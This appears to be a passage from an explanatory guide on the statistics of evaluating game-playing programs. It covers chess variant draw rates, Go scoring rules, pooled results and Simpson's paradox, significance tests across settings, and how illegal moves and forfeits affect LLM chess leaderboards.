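| Stalemate = win | stalemating the opponent wins | 53.0% | 51.1% |
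| Pawn one square | pawns never move two squares | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Pawn-back | pawns may move backwards | 51.1% | 50.1% |

Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, No castling and Stalemate = win had fewer draws than standard chess at both speeds, while Pawn one square and Pawn-back had the most draws. White's scores also limit how high the draw rates can be. White's score of 54.0% in Torpedo means the share of games White won was 8 percentage points higher than the share Black won, so at most 92% of the games were draws. In standard chess at the same speed, the limit is 98.4%.

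The team's later article, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, reports that counting stalemate as a win led to 2.4% fewer draws at one second per move but only 0.8% fewer at one minute. For each of the four variants, it gives the probability that the draw rate is lower than in standard chess as at least 99.9% in the fast games and at least 87% in the slow ones. The lower figure is partly due to the smaller sample. If the draw rates stayed the same over 10,000 slow games, it would also be above 99.9%.

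A rule change that reduces draws can give the stronger program more chances to win, which raises its Elo lead. If the change increases the first-move advantage, swapping sides also becomes more important. At one minute per move, an engine that always had White would appear 28 Elo too strong in Torpedo chess and 6 Elo too strong in standard chess.

These figures depend on the players as well as the rules. When AlphaZero played itself at standard chess with one minute per move, White scored 50.8%. In its 2017 match with Stockfish, played at the same speed, White scored 61%, because 25 of AlphaZero's 28 wins came with the white pieces. Draw rates also depend on the players. In the first human tournament without castling, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of the games were decisive. These were blitz games between people, who make far more mistakes than AlphaZero, so the figure doesn't show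 how much removing castling contributed.

The effect of a rule can also depend on the opening. In 1,000 fast games from the Dutch Defence, White did better in Torpedo and Stalemate = win than in standard chess, but not in No castling, although No castling was more decisive overall. The programs always played the move their search rated best, so the games differed only because of small timing effects in the search. These games are probably less informative than 1,000 independent games.

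Training can favour one set of rules over another. In Fischer Random chess, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, and in the doubly randomized version each side has its own order. Stockfish's developers added Fischer Random positions to the training data for version 15.1. They reported a gain of up to 50 Elo over version 15 in doubly randomized chess and said the gains were largest in Fischer Random. For standard chess, they reported only that the new version wins twice as many game pairs as it loses. That ratio leaves out drawn pairs, so readers can't tell how much larger the gain in Fischer Random was.

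Elo differences from different games are even harder to compare. AlphaZero won 91.2% of its 2018 games against Elmo, the leading shogi program, for a lead of at least 400 Elo. Its lead over Stockfish in chess was 52 Elo. Draws are common in top-level chess and compress the Elo scale, so the gap between these leads doesn't show that Elmo was much weaker at shogi than Stockfish was at chess.

### Board size and scoring in Go

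A 9 × 9 Go board has 81 points and a full-size board has 361, so a result on one is weak evidence of strength on the other. A baseline program's human rank can also differ between the two. The KLENT program played Pachi on the 9 × 9 board. Pachi's documentation rates it at about 7 dan on the KGS server for that board, but only 2 dan for the full-size board on an ordinary computer. Beating Pachi at 9 × 9 is an achievement, but it isn't evidence of 7-dan strength on a full-size board.

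The winner of a game can depend on the scoring rules. When two people finish a game of Go, they agree which stones are dead (unable to escape capture) and remove them before counting. Many programs instead use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board as alive. Silver and colleagues, for example, used these rules to score Go games that reached a length limit.

The first adversary against KataGo relied on a difference between scoring rules. It left stones in areas that KataGo effectively controlled, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules those stones still counted, so the adversary won. Human players would normally have removed them, and KataGo would have won. Whether this was a weakness in KataGo's play or in the scoring is debatable, but the 99.9% win rate can't be interpreted without knowing the scoring rule. The later ring attack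 doesn't depend on how dead stones are scored, because the adversary actually captures KataGo's stones.

### Why pooled results can mislead

Testers with results from several settings often add up all the games. This can reverse the ranking if the programs played different numbers of games in each setting. In this invented example, programs A and B play the same baseline at two speeds, without draws.

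| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast games | 80 of 100 (80%) | 675 of 900 (75%) |
| Slow games | 360 of 900 (40%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| All games | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 710 of 1,000 (71%) |

A has the higher win rate at both speeds, but B's overall win rate is 27 points higher because B played most of its games at the fast speed, where the baseline is much weaker. This reversal is known as *Simpson's paradox*. B's overall lead is nearly 13 standard errors from zero, so an ordinary significance test would wrongly show B to be stronger.

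The solution is to calculate the win rate in each setting first and then average them with the same weights for both programs:

combined score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

standard error = √(w₁² · SE₁² + w₂² · SE₂²)

With equal weights, A scores 60% and B 55%. The standard error of the 5-point difference is 3.3 points, so A's lead could easily be luck. If each program had played 500 games at each speed, the standard error would have been 2.0 points and the same lead would have been significant. An uneven schedule therefore wastes games even when the tester averages the results correctly.

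The weights depend on what the tester wants to know. Someone choosing an engine for blitz should give the slow games little or no weight. Any choice of weights favours A here, but when each program leads in one setting, the winner depends on the weights, so the tester should choose them before seeing the results.

### Significant in one setting but not in another

Suppose a program wins 54.0% of 1,000 fast games and 52.5% of 1,000 slow ones against the same baseline, without draws. The standard error of each win rate is 1.6 points. The fast result is 2.5 standard errors above 50% and the slow one is 1.6 above, so only the fast result is significant. Even so, these results don't show that the program is better only in fast games.

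The right test compares the two results with each other:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The difference is 1.5 points with a standard error of 2.2, so z is 0.7. If the program were equally good at both speeds, a difference at least this large would occur about half the time.

Two match results can both be statistically significant and still differ from each other. AlphaZero's leads over Stockfish in 2017 and 2018 were both far too large to be explained by luck, but its scores were 64.0% and 57.5%. The difference of 6.5 percentage points has a standard error of 2.3 points, which gives a z of about 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.005. If the games were independent, AlphaZero's lead was almost certainly smaller under the 2018 conditions.

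AlphaZero won all 28 decisive games in 2017 and 155 of 161, or 96%, in 2018. A program that wins 96% of its decisive games would win 28 out of 28 about a third of the time, so this difference doesn't show that the better conditions helped Stockfish win. Draws rose more clearly, from 72% to 84%, as they usually do with longer thinking times. Since the time limit, cores and memory all changed together, we can't tell from the two matches how much each of them mattered.

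As with comparing two programs through a baseline, detecting a difference in a program's lead between two settings takes four times as many games in total as detecting a lead of the same size in one setting. Most matches are too short to detect such a difference.

### Many settings with few games in each

Some studies cover many settings but measure each one less precisely. In *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games*, Soemers, Bams and colleagues (2024) studied which kinds of Monte Carlo tree search suit which games. This method evaluates moves by playing out many possible continuations. The researchers combined four ways of choosing what to explore, three settings for how widely to explore and five ways of playing out a game. The resulting 60 programs, plus a random player, had one second per move in 1,494 different games.

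They planned 20 plays for each two-player pairing they selected, but their computing budget covered only about a tenth of that work. They still ran 268,386 plays. After they removed games unsuitable for the analysis, plays against the random player and plays of a program against itself, 118,205 plays of 1,376 games remained. That is an average of about 86 plays per game, enough to give 20 plays each to about four of the 1,770 possible pairings of different programs.

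A single pairing of 20 plays can reliably detect only a large difference between two programs. Without draws, a program has to win at least 15 plays for a significant result, and it needs a true win rate of about 80% to have a good chance of doing so. With thousands of pairings, many of the significant results would also be false positives.

Soemers and colleagues therefore trained a statistical model to predict results from the programs' components and hundreds of features of each game, instead of trying to name the best program for each game. They tested it on games left out of its training. Its average error was about 22 percentage points of score, compared with 29 for always predicting the average. Part of the remaining error must come from luck in the results, since each result is based on so few plays.

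The design can't show that a particular program is best at a particular game, but it worked better for finding patterns that hold across many games. For example, programs that cut off their playouts after zero or four moves did badly regardless of the game, and results from the whole collection could be combined as evidence of this.

### Illegal moves and retries

A chess engine almost never proposes an illegal move, but a language model may lose track of the board and propose one, so the tester has to decide how many attempts the model gets. Kaggle Game Arena allows four attempts per move, after which the model loses the game. ChessBench LLM, another public leaderboard, allows one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. Its wording is unclear about whether the second illegal move has to come on the same turn.

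Such details can matter more than chess skill. Suppose a model needs to make 40 moves and each attempt has the same independent probability of being illegal.

| Rule | Forfeits if 1% of attempts are illegal | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First illegal move loses | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Second illegal move in the game loses | 6% | 61% | 99.9% |
| Two attempts per move | 0.4% | 10% | 80% |
| Four attempts per move | almost never | 0.03% | 6% |

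With an error rate of 5%, the same model would forfeit most of its games under one rule and almost none under another. A model that tracks a piece's position incorrectly may repeat its mistake, so attempts are not independent and retries help less than the table suggests, especially if the tester doesn't tell the model what was wrong.

### What a win by forfeit measures

A win by forfeit shows that the opponent failed to produce a legal move, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the winner plays chess. For example, the game list of ChessBench LLM includes several games from December 2025 in which GPT-5.1 won after two or four moves because Llama 3.3 70B had made two illegal moves. Any opponent that could make a legal first move would have done about as well.

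Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 games against model B, 35 of them by forfeit, and B wins the other 40 by checkmate. A's win rate is 60% overall but 38% in the 65 games that ended normally. The 60% figure is right for someone who needs a program that can finish a game unaided. The 38% figure is closer to chess skill, although it may still be biased. If B mostly made illegal moves in positions it was already losing, excluding those games understates A's skill. A's win rate could be anything from 25% to 60%, depending on how the 35 forfeited games would have ended.

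Testers should list forfeits separately from other losses. They could prevent most forfeits by giving the models a list of legal moves, but this makes the task easier and creates a new setting.

Crashes need a similar rule. If the program crashes or runs out of time, it is reasonable to count a loss, because a user would have the same problem. If the tester's network fails, it is better to replay the game. The tester should set this rule before the match and apply it regardless of who is winning. ChessBench LLM sets no time limit per move, but the companies' servers can still time out, so a slow model may lose for a reason unrelated to its moves.

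### The games behind Game Arena's ratings

Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a chess exhibition for eight models. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* describes it as a knockout tournament seeded by preliminary matches. A knockout is a poor way to rank models, because one bad match eliminates a strong model and most pairs never meet. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* said the leaderboard would instead use over a hundred matches between every pair of models.

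According to the platform's 2026 description, each pair of models plays 40 chess games. If there are no draws, a model has to win 27 of the 40 for a significant result against one opponent, whereas in a 100-game match it would need 61. A model's rating is more precise than its result against one opponent because it combines results against all of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rating has an interval of about 37 Elo either way, roughly the same as for a match of 230 to 350 games between equal players, depending on the draw rate.

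Anyone who cites a rank from the leaderboard should include its date. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) listed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash as the top two chess models in February 2026, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads the later ratings in the first section. Carbon's rating there can't be compared with one from ChessBench LLM, which adjusts its scale to resemble Lichess ratings and treats illegal moves differently.
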